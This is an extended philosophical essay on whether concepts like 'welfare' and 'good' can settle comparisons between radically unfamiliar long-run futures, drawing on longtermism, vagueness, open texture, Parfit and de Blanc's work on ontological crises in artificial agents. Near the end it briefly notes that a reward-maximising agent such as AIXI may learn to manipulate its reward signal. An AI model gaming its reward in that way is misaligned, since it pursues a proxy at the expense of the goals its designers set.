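# Can Present Concepts of Value Evaluate Radically Unfamiliar Long-Run Futures?

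## What does it mean to ask whether our values can judge the far future?

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the main one. Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong view in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, separates the strong view's two versions. One is a claim about what makes our actions valuable, and the other is a claim about what we ought to do.

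The argument usually starts with an estimate of how many people will live in the future. Suppose humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years (ten million centuries) from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. The expected number of future people (each possible number weighted by its probability) is then at least a hundred trillion (0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴). If those people matter as much as we do, a small change in how their lives go, or in whether they live at all, can outweigh almost anything we do for the present.

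To set priorities, a longtermist has to do more than count future people. They have to judge how much better one whole future would be than another, where a whole future is everything that would happen from now on if events took a particular course. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future it then gets is 10% as good as the best it could feasibly reach. Removing every threat to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of that best future. Leaving the threats alone and raising the quality of the surviving future to its maximum would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. The second gain is 36 times the first, which is why MacAskill thinks longtermists have paid too little attention to what happens after survival.

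That argument depends on the figure of 10%, which is a ratio between the values of two futures, and MacAskill also holds that we should act as if we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like". When MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best, they add the qualifier "if applicable". The rival policy of working only to prevent existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some comparable permanent loss, also requires value judgments. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this exclusive focus would be right if likely futures were dichotomous in value, and nobody can check whether they are without valuing them.

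### Futures unlike the present

Most of the hundred trillion would live so far ahead that technology may have changed what a person is. Our descendants could differ from us in body and mind. In the literature on transhumanism, the movement in favour of using technology to pass beyond human limits, one list of thresholds defines a "posthuman condition". A world qualifies if it has any one of these features:

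- a population above a trillion
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
- psychological suffering so reduced that it rarely occurs
- any other change as large or as deep

The conditions on this list differ in how unfamiliar they are. A population of a trillion ordinary people would qualify even if no one's genes were altered, and we would know roughly how to think about their lives. A 500-year life is at least continuous with ours, since someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. Control over sensory input is stranger, because we learn about the world and meet other people through our senses, and it is unclear what knowledge or company would amount to for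 someone who chose what their senses received. The beings who might live in these conditions are harder to evaluate than the conditions themselves. A posthuman, as the term is used here, is a biological or artificial descendant of humanity that technical change has made no longer human.

Digital minds are a second source of unfamiliarity. These are minds that run on computers, whether copied from a human brain or built from scratch. An operator could copy such a mind, pause it for a century, run it faster, or join it with another, so facts that hold for every person we have ever met would no longer be fixed.

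Other futures are hard to judge because of their physical scale. A civilisation might spread across galaxies and last for trillions of years, or go on without end, or create new universes. Its inhabitants could be people much like us, each with a life we could judge, but we have no experience of a whole that large or long-lasting.

### What the comparisons measure

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers have three main theories of what it consists in, and one example shows how they differ. A retired teacher spends ten years writing a history of her village. She believes the neighbours love it, and she dies without learning that none of them opened it.

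According to hedonism, welfare is pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience. The teacher enjoyed her belief and never lost it, so the unread book did not make her life worse. On the preference view, welfare is getting what one wants, or perhaps what one would want if better informed. The teacher wanted actual readers, so her life went worse than she thought. On an objective list view, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a being whether or not it wants or enjoys them. A philosopher with such a list would count what she learned about the village as good for her and might count her mistake about the neighbours as bad for her.

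Flourishing is an older idea that goes back to Aristotle. It means living well as the kind of being one is, by exercising the capacities characteristic of that kind. Wolves and human beings flourish differently, so the standard for the teacher comes from what human beings characteristically do, which is to reason, make things, and live among others.

Theories of well-being seldom disagree much about ordinary lives. People mostly want friends and enjoy having them, and friendship is on nearly everyone's list of what makes a life good. Someone comparing two towns or two health policies can therefore often do so without choosing a theory. But this agreement depends on how human minds happen to work. Someone could design a mind that gets no pleasure from anything it wants, and anyone judging how well its life went would have to choose between the theories.

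Longtermist comparisons often add a further step, from single lives to a total. On the simplest view the value of a future is the sum

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where n is the number of beings who ever live in it and each w is the lifetime welfare of one of them, negative if the life is bad. Writing this down takes a definite count of beings and a common scale for all of them. For human populations we take the count for granted, and we argue only about the scale.

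### Four ways an evaluation can fail

A person who cannot say which of two futures is better may simply be unable to predict the facts. A couple choosing between two June dates for an outdoor wedding know that dry weather is better than wet, but not which day will be dry. Longtermists worry a great deal about an extreme form of this problem that they call cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act makes the long run better or worse.

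A person can also know the facts without knowing their value. A widow may know that her husband would have hated a public memorial and how much it would comfort their children, but not know whether the wishes of the dead count, even though she thinks that question has an answer. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) extends the term "cluelessness" to value, arguing that we may be significantly or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future is good on balance. Such ignorance could come from missing facts, missing moral knowledge, or both.

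A question is indeterminate when it has no settled answer, which is different from having an answer that nobody knows. Williams illustrates the difference in *Indeterminate Oughts*. Suppose a voter promised to vote for a candidate for party president, but has forgotten whether the promise was to Mary or to her rival. There is still a fact about what the voter promised, and a witness could supply it. Now suppose instead that Mary asked for support at a noisy party, and the voter said "I should think so" and raised a glass. Even a perfect recording of the evening might not settle whether that was a promise. Such cases are probably common. As Gamester observes in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, some actions are clearly permissible and others clearly impermissible, with borderline cases in between.

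The usual tool for such cases is the sharpening, which is one admissible way of making a vague concept precise. For example, someone could stipulate that a heap of sand needs at least 50 grains, or at least 200, without misusing the word "heap". A minimum of two or of ten million would be a misuse, because three grains are not a heap and a million piled together are. A pile of 120 grains is a heap on the 50-grain sharpening but not on the 200-grain one, so it is indeterminate whether it is a heap. In general, a statement is settled as true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, settled as false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

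Under this rule, vagueness in a word like "welfare" need not spoil every comparison that uses it. "If 120 grains make a heap, so do 121" is true wherever one draws the line, even though it is unsettled whether either number makes a heap. Likewise, one future is determinately better than another if it is better on every admissible sharpening of "better". A future containing only agony could rank below an ordinary happy one on every sharpening. How many comparisons are determinate depends on how widely the sharpenings differ and on what makes a sharpening admissible. Common usage determines which sharpenings of "heap" are admissible. When "welfare" is applied to minds that nobody has ever met, usage may rule out very few sharpenings, or there may be too little usage to give the word a meaning that could be sharpened.

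Some philosophers reject this picture of vagueness. They hold that there is an exact smallest heap and that we can never know how many grains it has. If they are right, what looks like indeterminacy is another kind of ignorance, one that no investigation would remove.

The remaining failure is incomparability. Two outcomes are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Consider a young woman who could become a nurse or a cellist and who, after long thought, finds neither life better. If the two lives were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary for the nurse, would make that life better. The higher salary does not seem to make nursing the better life, so the two lives are incomparable.

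Incomparability is easy to confuse with indeterminacy, and philosophers disagree about which one hard career choices involve. If the comparison is indeterminate, each way of making "better life" precise may still rank the two careers, but the rankings conflict. If the careers are incomparable, it is settled that neither is better and that they are not equally good. The cases also call for different responses. A weather forecast would help the couple, and moral reflection might help the widow. The voter at the party may have to decide what to treat as a promise, since there is nothing further to find out, and the young woman has to choose without a ranking.

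### Earlier statements of the doubt

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that an era of superhuman minds would be "simply too different" for our traditional ideas of good and evil to apply. Those ideas, he argued, assume isolated, unchanging minds with only thin channels of communication between them. Minds that exchange thoughts at enormous rates, and can copy and merge parts of themselves, would violate this assumption. Vinge did not conclude that ethics would end, and suggested, for example, distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

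Philosophers took up the question later and diagnosed the problem differently. Roden (2011) described a trap for people who rely on ethical frameworks made by and for humans. They cannot take account of posthuman values that lie beyond those frameworks, yet they cannot give up the duty to do so. Roden's book *Posthuman Life* adds that we cannot anticipate how posthumans will assess the world, because we are not posthuman. Søren Holm, in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (2016), concluded that assessing the ethical desirability of such a future is "close to impossible". Roden's complaint is about what humans can access, which seems to be a problem of ignorance, while Vinge's is that a set of concepts has lost the basis it depends on. Holm's verdict, taken by itself, would fit any of the four failures.

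People who work on longtermism increasingly suspected that human moral concepts might have no precise extension to very new cases. A rough research proposal, posted in an online discussion of that idea, named the problem "evaluative indeterminacy" and described a strong and a moderate version. The strong version, with roots in Wittgenstein and Quine, is that we cannot make meaningful judgments about situations too unfamiliar to us. The moderate version is that we can make such judgments, but they are underdetermined. Even if we required judges to be consistent and know all the relevant facts, two judges who met every requirement could reach different verdicts, because they had different starting points or because the requirements left some details of the process open.

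One reason to take either version seriously is that we may replace the concepts we now use to judge. Suppose a mature science of consciousness does not include the concepts "pleasure" or "desire". Anyone whose goal was to increase pleasure would then face an ontological crisis, which occurs when the best account of the world no longer contains the categories in which a goal is stated.

The proposal also lists the judgments most at risk, including population ethics on an astronomical scale, the consciousness and moral standing of new kinds of mind, and the value of alien or posthuman civilisations. The list also covers the possibility that theories which now roughly agree, such as hedonism and the preference view, will give different verdicts. Two more exotic entries are the ethics of creating universes and the ethics of "acausal" effects, which our choices might have on other parts of a multiverse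 without causing anything there. The proposal acknowledges that some of these questions might not make sense on scrutiny, and a question that makes no sense does not threaten a plan in the way an unanswered one does. But longtermists cannot set the whole list aside, because the moral standing of digital minds alone could decide whether a future full of them is worth anything.

### A billion runs of one mind

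An imaginary case involves many of these judgments at once. An operator runs a single digital mind a billion times. Each run thinks at 1,000 times human speed. The runs can merge their memories, and each can rewrite its own desires. How good is a future that contains this system and little else?

- Do the runs feel anything, and would "pleasure" and "suffering" be the right words for what they feel?
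- Are they a billion beings or one, and does the count change when their memories begin to differ, or when they merge?
- Does an hour of pleasure mean an hour by the wall clock or by the clock of the run?
- If a run rewrites its desires so that it wants exactly what it already has, is it better off, and do its old desires still count?
- What would it be for a run to flourish, if it belongs to no kind with characteristic capacities of its own?
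- If the system never stops, does its value have a total?

If we cannot answer one of these questions, we also have to ask what kind of failure that is. An observer who knew every physical fact about the machine, including every state of its memory, and who made no mistakes in reasoning might still not be able to say how many beings it contains.

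## Why might words such as "welfare" and "good" have no settled answer in unfamiliar cases?

If an observer knows every physical fact about the machine and still cannot count the beings in it, the problem may be the word "being", which people learned to use in a world where each body had one mind. Evaluative words such as "welfare" and "good" may fail in the same way. Three general arguments support this view, based on how words get their meaning, where moral intuitions come from, and what happens when measures that usually agree begin to differ.

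### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's first example, the animal next door looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People who talk about cats have always taken for granted that cats do not do these things, and nothing they have said or done so far decides whether the animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

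Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about which piles count as heaps, whereas a word with open texture may be clear in every case that has come up. Shapiro and Roberts take the example of "mother" from a dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so nobody had to decide which role made her the mother. Once medicine separated the roles, the established use of the word didn't settle which woman was the mother. Waismann thought that more exact rules can remove vagueness but never open texture, because we don't know in advance which cases the rules will fail to cover.

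Applied to welfare, the argument runs:

1. People learned to use "welfare" for lives in which certain facts always held. Each mind had one body, for example, and nobody could rewrite their own desires at will.
2. This usage settles how the word applies only where those facts hold or where their absence makes no difference.
3. Nothing apart from usage settles how the word applies elsewhere.
4. For some possible future beings those facts would not hold, and their absence would make a difference.
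5. So there is no settled answer to how well the lives of some of those beings would go.

If its premises are true, this argument shows that the indeterminacy is real, because no discovery about the beings would supply an answer. The second and third premises are the doubtful ones.

One common defence of the second premise is weak. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises Waismann as reasoning that because we cannot envisage every possible situation, no set of rules can determine how an empirical word applies in all of them. This does not follow, since the rule that a whole number is even if it divides by two without remainder covers numbers that nobody has thought of. Ben-Yami complains in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and the cat passage supports the complaint. Waismann begins it by asking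 whether one could ever be certain that there is a cat next door, but people are often uncertain about questions that have answers.

A defender of the second premise therefore needs a specific reason to think that our use of "welfare" contains no rule that covers unfamiliar cases. One such reason is that hedonism, the preference view and objective list views all fit ordinary usage fairly well but would extend it to those cases in different ways.

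Shapiro and Roberts mention several ways to fill a gap in a word's meaning. The community can decide the new cases, the word can acquire two senses, or people can coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". This clears up the language, but if both women want to raise the child, a court still has to choose between them, and the new terms give it no basis for choosing. "Welfare" has the same difficulty. We could coin one word for a digital mind's pleasures and another for its satisfied desires, describe its whole life in both vocabularies, and still not know whether creating it would be a good idea.

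### Where moral intuitions come from

Moral indefinability is the view that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices as we would like. The main argument for it is historical:

1. Moral intuitions evolved because they helped our ancestors to coordinate. They are responses to particular kinds of situation, and the pressures that produced them sometimes conflicted.
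2. We build our general moral principles out of these intuitions.
3. Principles with this origin need not give useful, or even consistent, answers in situations of a very different kind.
4. Choices between whole long-run futures differ from ancestral situations both in scale and in how extreme the trade-offs are.
5. So we should not expect our principles to give consistent answers about such futures.

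People who accept this conclusion may be left with a theory with one of three defects. The mildest is incompleteness, which means that the theory implies neither a claim nor its denial, even though it matters which is true. Such a theory might rank human civilisations but not imply whether a civilisation of merging minds would be better or worse than any of them.

Another possible defect is a special kind of vagueness, in which we accept an imprecise claim but reject every way of making it precise. "It is good for people to get what they want" may seem right, although every exact account of which wants count has results we cannot accept. This is a worse problem than the vagueness of "heap", which we can tolerate sharpening to mean at least 50 grains, even though that number is slightly arbitrary. If we can tolerate no sharpening of a moral claim, we cannot apply the rule that a statement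 is settled when every admissible sharpening agrees, because there are no admissible sharpenings to compare.

The last defect is contradiction. Many people believe that a couple who choose not to have children do nothing bad, and also that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because nobody had children. We could reconcile these beliefs by applying one principle to choices that affect fewer than some number of lives and a different principle to larger choices, but any number we picked would be arbitrary.

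By itself, this argument shows only that our judgments may be unreliable, which is a kind of ignorance. Human intuitions about time also developed under narrow conditions, in which nobody travelled at close to the speed of light. They mislead us about fast-moving clocks, but there is still a fact about what such a clock will read. To conclude that some moral questions have no answer, we must also assume that there is no moral truth beyond what our intuitions, suitably corrected, support. This assumption is easy to accept for someone who thinks moral claims are like tastes, since nobody expects a simple and exact theory of which foods they enjoy. Those who think moral claims state independent facts will reject it and look for a better way to discover those facts.

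Perhaps correction could supply the missing answers even if, as antirealists believe, there are no independent moral facts. MacAskill suggests that an antirealist can replace "the correct moral view" with "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". But this gives a single answer only if there is one ideal process, or if all ideal processes lead to the same answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt both. People who reflect have to set what the essay calls "free parameters", such as how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, how much weight to give simplicity against intuition, and which arguments to find persuasive.

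Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on exactly what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences no one has had yet. If antirealism is true and these choices are free, the historical argument leads to indeterminacy.

### Agreement that ends at the extremes

People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) uses this statistical fact to explain disagreements about happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries rank highest when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries rank highest when they ask how meaningful life is.

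A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family, who is happy, and a prisoner in constant pain, who is not. She cannot learn from these cases whether the word refers to satisfaction with life or to pleasant feeling. Two children might form different concepts and still agree about nearly everything, including whether Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They would notice the difference only when asked to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

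Alexander thinks that moral theories diverge even more sharply in extreme cases than measures of strength do, since the man with the strongest arm still has a good grip. A utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might turn all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria, which the believer would regard as an abomination rather than a close second to her ideal future.

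According to Forethought, the agreement between theories of welfare about ordinary lives is likely to end in the same way, because better technology would let people aim much more exactly at one kind of welfare. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The argument, then, is this:

1. Theories of welfare mostly agree about ordinary lives because the things they value usually occur together.
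2. So our judgments about ordinary lives say little about how much each of those things matters by itself.
3. In some possible futures, those things would come apart by enormous amounts.
4. So our judgments about ordinary lives do not settle how these futures compare.

We can score each option by how much pleasure it contains and how many preferences it satisfies. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight we give to pleasure, and 1 − w the weight we give to satisfied preferences. Suppose two options available today are X, which scores (12, 11), and Y, which scores (8, 9). The value of X is 12w + 11(1 − w) = 11 + w, and that of Y is 8w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − w. X is ahead by 2 + 2w, which is positive whatever the weight.

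Two futures might each be created by people with great power and a single aim. Future A scores (1000, 1) and future B scores (1, 1000). Their values are 1 + 999w and 1000 − 999w, so A is better exactly when w is more than one half.

| Weight on pleasure | X | Y | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1000 |
| 0.25 | 11.25 | 8.75 | 250.75 | 750.25 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 500.5 | 500.5 |
| 0.75 | 11.75 | 8.25 | 750.25 | 250.75 |
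| 1 | 12 | 8 | 1000 | 1 |

Comparisons like the one between X and Y teach us nothing about the right weight, however many we make, because every weight ranks X above Y. We can learn more from less typical cases. Anyone who thinks that the teacher's life went worse because nobody read her book must give some weight to satisfied preferences. But such cases narrow the range of weights only roughly, and the remaining uncertainty matters much more in the extreme futures. Raising the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 increases X's lead over Y from 2.9 to 3.1, but it moves future A from about 100 points behind B to about 100 points ahead.

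Future A might not even be better than the present, X. It is better if pleasure gets more than about 1% of the weight, but a pure preference theorist would score the change from X to A as a fall from 11 to 1.

The figure of one half also depends on the units. If we count satisfied preferences in units a tenth the size, every preference score becomes ten times as large, and A beats B only when w exceeds 10/11. X still beats Y, because it is ahead on both measures whatever units we use. So we need an exchange rate between pleasure and satisfied preferences to compare A with B, but not to compare X with Y.

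This arithmetic does not show whether the exchange rate is unknown or does not exist. If there is one correct weight, we simply don't know whether A is better than B. If several weights are admissible, some on each side of the crossover, the comparison is indeterminate. If the admissible weights vary widely but all lie above the crossover, A is determinately better even though the exact weight is not settled. Divergence therefore makes indeterminacy possible, but a separate argument, such as one from open texture or antirealism, is needed to show that more than one weight is admissible.

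### Judging cases that have never occurred

Some philosophers would object to judging such remote cases at all. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses their worry using an imaginary machine that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body on Earth, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The question is whether the person who wakes up on Mars is the same person as the traveller. Parfit thinks Wittgenstein would have said we can learn little from the story. Quine complained that to ask questions of this kind is to assume that words have "logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with".

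Parfit answers that the complaint might be justified if we had no reactions to such cases, but most of us have strong beliefs about them, and these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. Some readers are sure that the machine is a fast way to travel, and others are sure that it kills the person who uses it. One could defend judgments about strange futures on similar grounds, since few people would be unsure how to judge a galaxy of digital minds that were all in agony and begging for it to stop.

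However, a strong reaction does not guarantee that there is a right answer, as Parfit's own conclusions show. He argues that the question "Am I about to die?" need not always have a yes-or-no answer, though most people believe it must. If a club stops meeting and some of its members later start one with the same name and rules, we may know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether it is the same club, because there may be no fact to know. Parfit calls such questions empty, and thinks that in some imaginary cases a question about one's own survival is empty too.

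In *A Response* (1987), Parfit also granted part of the original worry. He accepted that our concepts may fail to apply if we "imagine away the scaffolding of natural facts" that they presuppose. He explained that he meant the imaginary cases to throw light on our beliefs, not our concepts. He had given "little more than a glance" to one case, in which two people fuse into one, because it seemed doubtful. Longtermists may need to examine that case more closely, since digital minds might be able to merge.

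For judging long-run futures, whether we can imagine what one of Parfit's examples would involve matters more than whether it could really happen. Parfit calls a case deeply impossible if it breaks the laws of nature, and merely technically impossible if it does not but could still never be brought about in practice. Even deeply impossible cases can be useful, as when Einstein asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light at the speed of light.

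Parfit contrasts a case we cannot imagine with one we can understand. The first is the Utility Monster, which Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much from resources that total happiness would be greatest if it got nearly everything and everyone else went hungry. To outweigh billions of people, its life would have to be millions of times as good as the best life we know of, and Parfit says we cannot imagine this "even in the dimmest way". The second is Z, an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living. If we rank outcomes by total welfare, a large enough Z is better than ten billion people with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit regards Z as only technically impossible, and we can understand it by imagining a life that is barely worth living and then supposing that there are a great many.

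This suggests that the size of a future is less of an obstacle to evaluating it than the strangeness of its inhabitants. Galaxies full of ordinary people would be like Z, whereas a single mind with a million times our capacity for joy would be like the Monster. Nobody can picture a trillion lives, but arithmetic partly makes up for that. We have nothing similar to help us understand an experience that no human being has had.

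Still, being unable to imagine something is only a form of ignorance. A person blind from birth cannot picture red, but there is a fact about which tomatoes are red. Parfit's examples show that we can grasp some unfamiliar cases, but they don't show whether the others have answers.

### Could "good" refer to something beyond our usage?

Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks. They can reply to the argument from open texture by denying that usage alone settles how words apply. Waismann asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now think that chemists could find out whether it was gold. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we started with, and it did so before anyone knew what that nature was.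 As Shapiro and Roberts point out, we used to define gold by its spectrum and now define it by its atomic number, yet intuitively the concept has not changed. If "good" works like "gold", a posthuman life has a definite value even if no human could ever work out what it is.

The realist then has to explain how "good" came to refer to one particular property. Richard Boyd's answer is that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates our use of it. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a short introduction to the debate, illustrates this with the word "right". If what in fact governs our practice of praising actions is whether they maximise happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness, even for speakers who have never heard of utilitarianism and in situations nobody has thought about.

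In 1992 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's theory by imagining a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and whom to praise, but where a different property regulates the word. Suppose this property is obedience to certain duties. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise in order to make people happier, and a local says it is wrong. On Boyd's theory they are talking about different properties, so both may be correct. But surely they disagree. If the people of some planet used "water" for a different clear liquid, we would not think they disagreed with us about water. As Levy presents the objection in *Moore on Twin Earth*, the moral disagreement would be merely verbal if Boyd were right, and it does not seem to be.

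Levy thinks the objection fails, and *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* also defends the causal theory against it. Jorn Sonderholm tried to explain away the intuition that the two speakers disagree, and Horgan and Timmons defended the intuition in a reply, *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The matter is not closed, although *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) says that extending the causal theory to moral words "has proven difficult".

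Even if Horgan and Timmons's objection to Boyd succeeds, it counts against only one account of how "good" could have got a determinate reference, so it does not show that the word lacks one. A realist may instead hold that goodness is a non-natural property that we recognise by reason. The objection does not apply to that position, but its defenders still need to explain how "good" picks out that property rather than another.

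The causal theory also has a problem with unfamiliar futures that does not depend on Twin Earth. In ordinary lives pleasure and satisfied desire occur together, so whatever has regulated our use of "welfare" has probably involved both. That history does not determine which of them the word should apply to when only one is present. Gold has a single underlying structure that explains its colour, weight and spectrum, but welfare may have no such structure. Shapiro and Roberts observe that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges, each for good reasons, and that it is often unclear whether a word is meant to name a natural kind. "Welfare" could be a word like "vegetable", which does not name one.

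If realists can overcome these difficulties, questions about what is good would have settled answers even in unfamiliar cases, but we would not know those answers, and our ignorance might be severe. Forethought expects that if realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as weird and even alien.

Moral Twin Earth is also somewhat reassuring for people who do not accept realism. If the visitor and the local really disagree, they must mean the same thing by "right" despite their different standards, perhaps because both use the word to settle what to do. "Good" could then keep its meaning in any future, however strange, since we can always ask whether to bring that future about. "Welfare" is more likely to lose its meaning, because it also has to describe how a life goes for a particular being. Sharing a meaning also does not guarantee that either the visitor or the local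 is right.

### How other concepts were extended

Many concepts have outgrown the cases for which people first needed them. Numbers began as a way of counting, and counting sheep does not tell anyone what −1 times −1 is. The ordinary laws of arithmetic do. Since anything times 0 is 0,

0 = (−1) × (1 + (−1)) = (−1) × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = −1 + (−1) × (−1),

and so (−1) × (−1) must be 1. Mathematicians did have to decide to keep those laws when they admitted negative numbers. Once they had, the answer followed, and there was nothing left to disagree about.

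Infinite collections forced a harder choice, between two tests of size that always agree for finite collections. The first test is that two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. The second is that one collection is larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. The first test gives the whole numbers and the even numbers the same size, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on for ever. The second gives the whole numbers a larger size, because they include the odd numbers as well. Georg Cantor built a theory of infinite size on the first test. It proved consistent and fruitful enough that mathematicians adopted it, and they kept other measures for other purposes.

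A reader's reply to Alexander's essay gives a similar example from geometry. Parallel lines on a flat plane stay the same distance apart, but in curved space they may converge or separate, and mathematicians had to develop new tools to describe this.

Parfit extends an everyday concept by asking what we wanted it for. Suppose someone who has gone blind receives artificial eyes that send the right signals along the optic nerve and give her the same visual experiences as before. If seeing must have its normal cause, she does not see. But what she has is just as good as sight, as a way of knowing what is in front of her and as a source of pleasure, so it hardly matters whether we call it seeing.

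These extensions worked for different reasons. Arithmetic had explicit laws that everyone wanted to preserve, gold had a hidden structure for chemists to discover, and artificial eyes would do everything that people value in natural ones. Welfare has some of these advantages. Nearly everyone accepts that a life which is better in every respect is better overall. This principle settles the comparison of X with Y, and would for minds of any kind, but it does not settle the comparison of A with B. In that case, the things people want from a good life no longer all favor the same option, just as the two tests of size gave different answers for infinite collections. Mathematicians could keep both tests and use whichever suited the problem, but people who can bring about only one of the two futures have to choose.

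## Can preferences measure value when desires can be designed and the world redescribed?

A preference theorist can rank future B, with its 1,000 points of satisfied preferences, above future A without an exchange rate. But before she can assign those points, she has to know what each preference is for and whether the world contains that thing, and she has to believe that satisfying the preference benefits whoever has it. We rarely worry about either requirement with human beings. If a neighbour wants a dog, we can tell whether he has one, and we don't usually ask who gave him the desire.

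Suppose a woman wants each of her descendants to have a home of their own. Three centuries later, her descendants are digital minds who copy themselves, merge, and move between computers. It is unclear whether she got what she wanted, because she had grandchildren and houses in mind and never formed a view about anything else.

### Preferences about things that may not exist

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an artificial agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by how atoms move. It then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. The agent now understands the region better, but it can no longer work out which states meet its goal.

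A designer could avoid this kind of crisis by giving the agent goals about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. The theoretical agent AIXI, for example, tries only to maximise the numbers that arrive through its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we build such agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Human preferences, like the retired teacher's wish for readers, are not usually about sensations either.

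De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal from an old model of the world to a new one. Each model has a finite number of possible states, which the agent never observes directly. When the agent takes action x, the world changes state, and a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any one state to another. The agent then receives a sensation, and a table A gives the probability of each sensation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models' tables.

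A translation φ assigns to each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then an average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t),

where t runs over the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models, never on what anyone has named their states, and that models with nearly the same structure match up nearly state for state. He also looks for a translation back, written here as ψ. A good pair of translations lets each model imitate the other. If we start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what action x will do, and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Each model should also reproduce the other's predictions about sensations. So the method searches for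 the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here ψT₀ˣφ means "apply φ, then T₀ˣ, then ψ". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities imitates another. For a single state it is Σ p log(p/q), where p comes from the original table and q from the imitation, and D adds this up over all the states. It is zero for a perfect imitation and grows when the imitation treats likely events as unlikely. (The published formula has an extra factor in each sensation term that does not fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

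His worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a computer search from random starting values, which settled on several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

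| Square in the new model | Old left end | Old second square | Old third square | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the longer corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

The result is harder to interpret if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left. By the same table, the new second square is worth 1 and the middle square is worth 0.503. The old model had two squares between the ends and the new one has three. The agent may know exactly where it is standing, and there is nothing further to learn about which of the old two squares the middle one "was". So the 0.503 isn't the chance that the middle square was the old second one, although it resembles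 the value of such a gamble. An agent that must act may need such a number, but it hasn't learned anything about its original goal by calculating it.

The method also matches states only by how they relate to actions and sensations. If an old model contained a person in pain and an actor perfectly imitating one, and the two played exactly the same part in its predictions, a translation that swapped them would score as well as one that matched each correctly. Anyone who cares what other beings feel would want to rule out such a swap.

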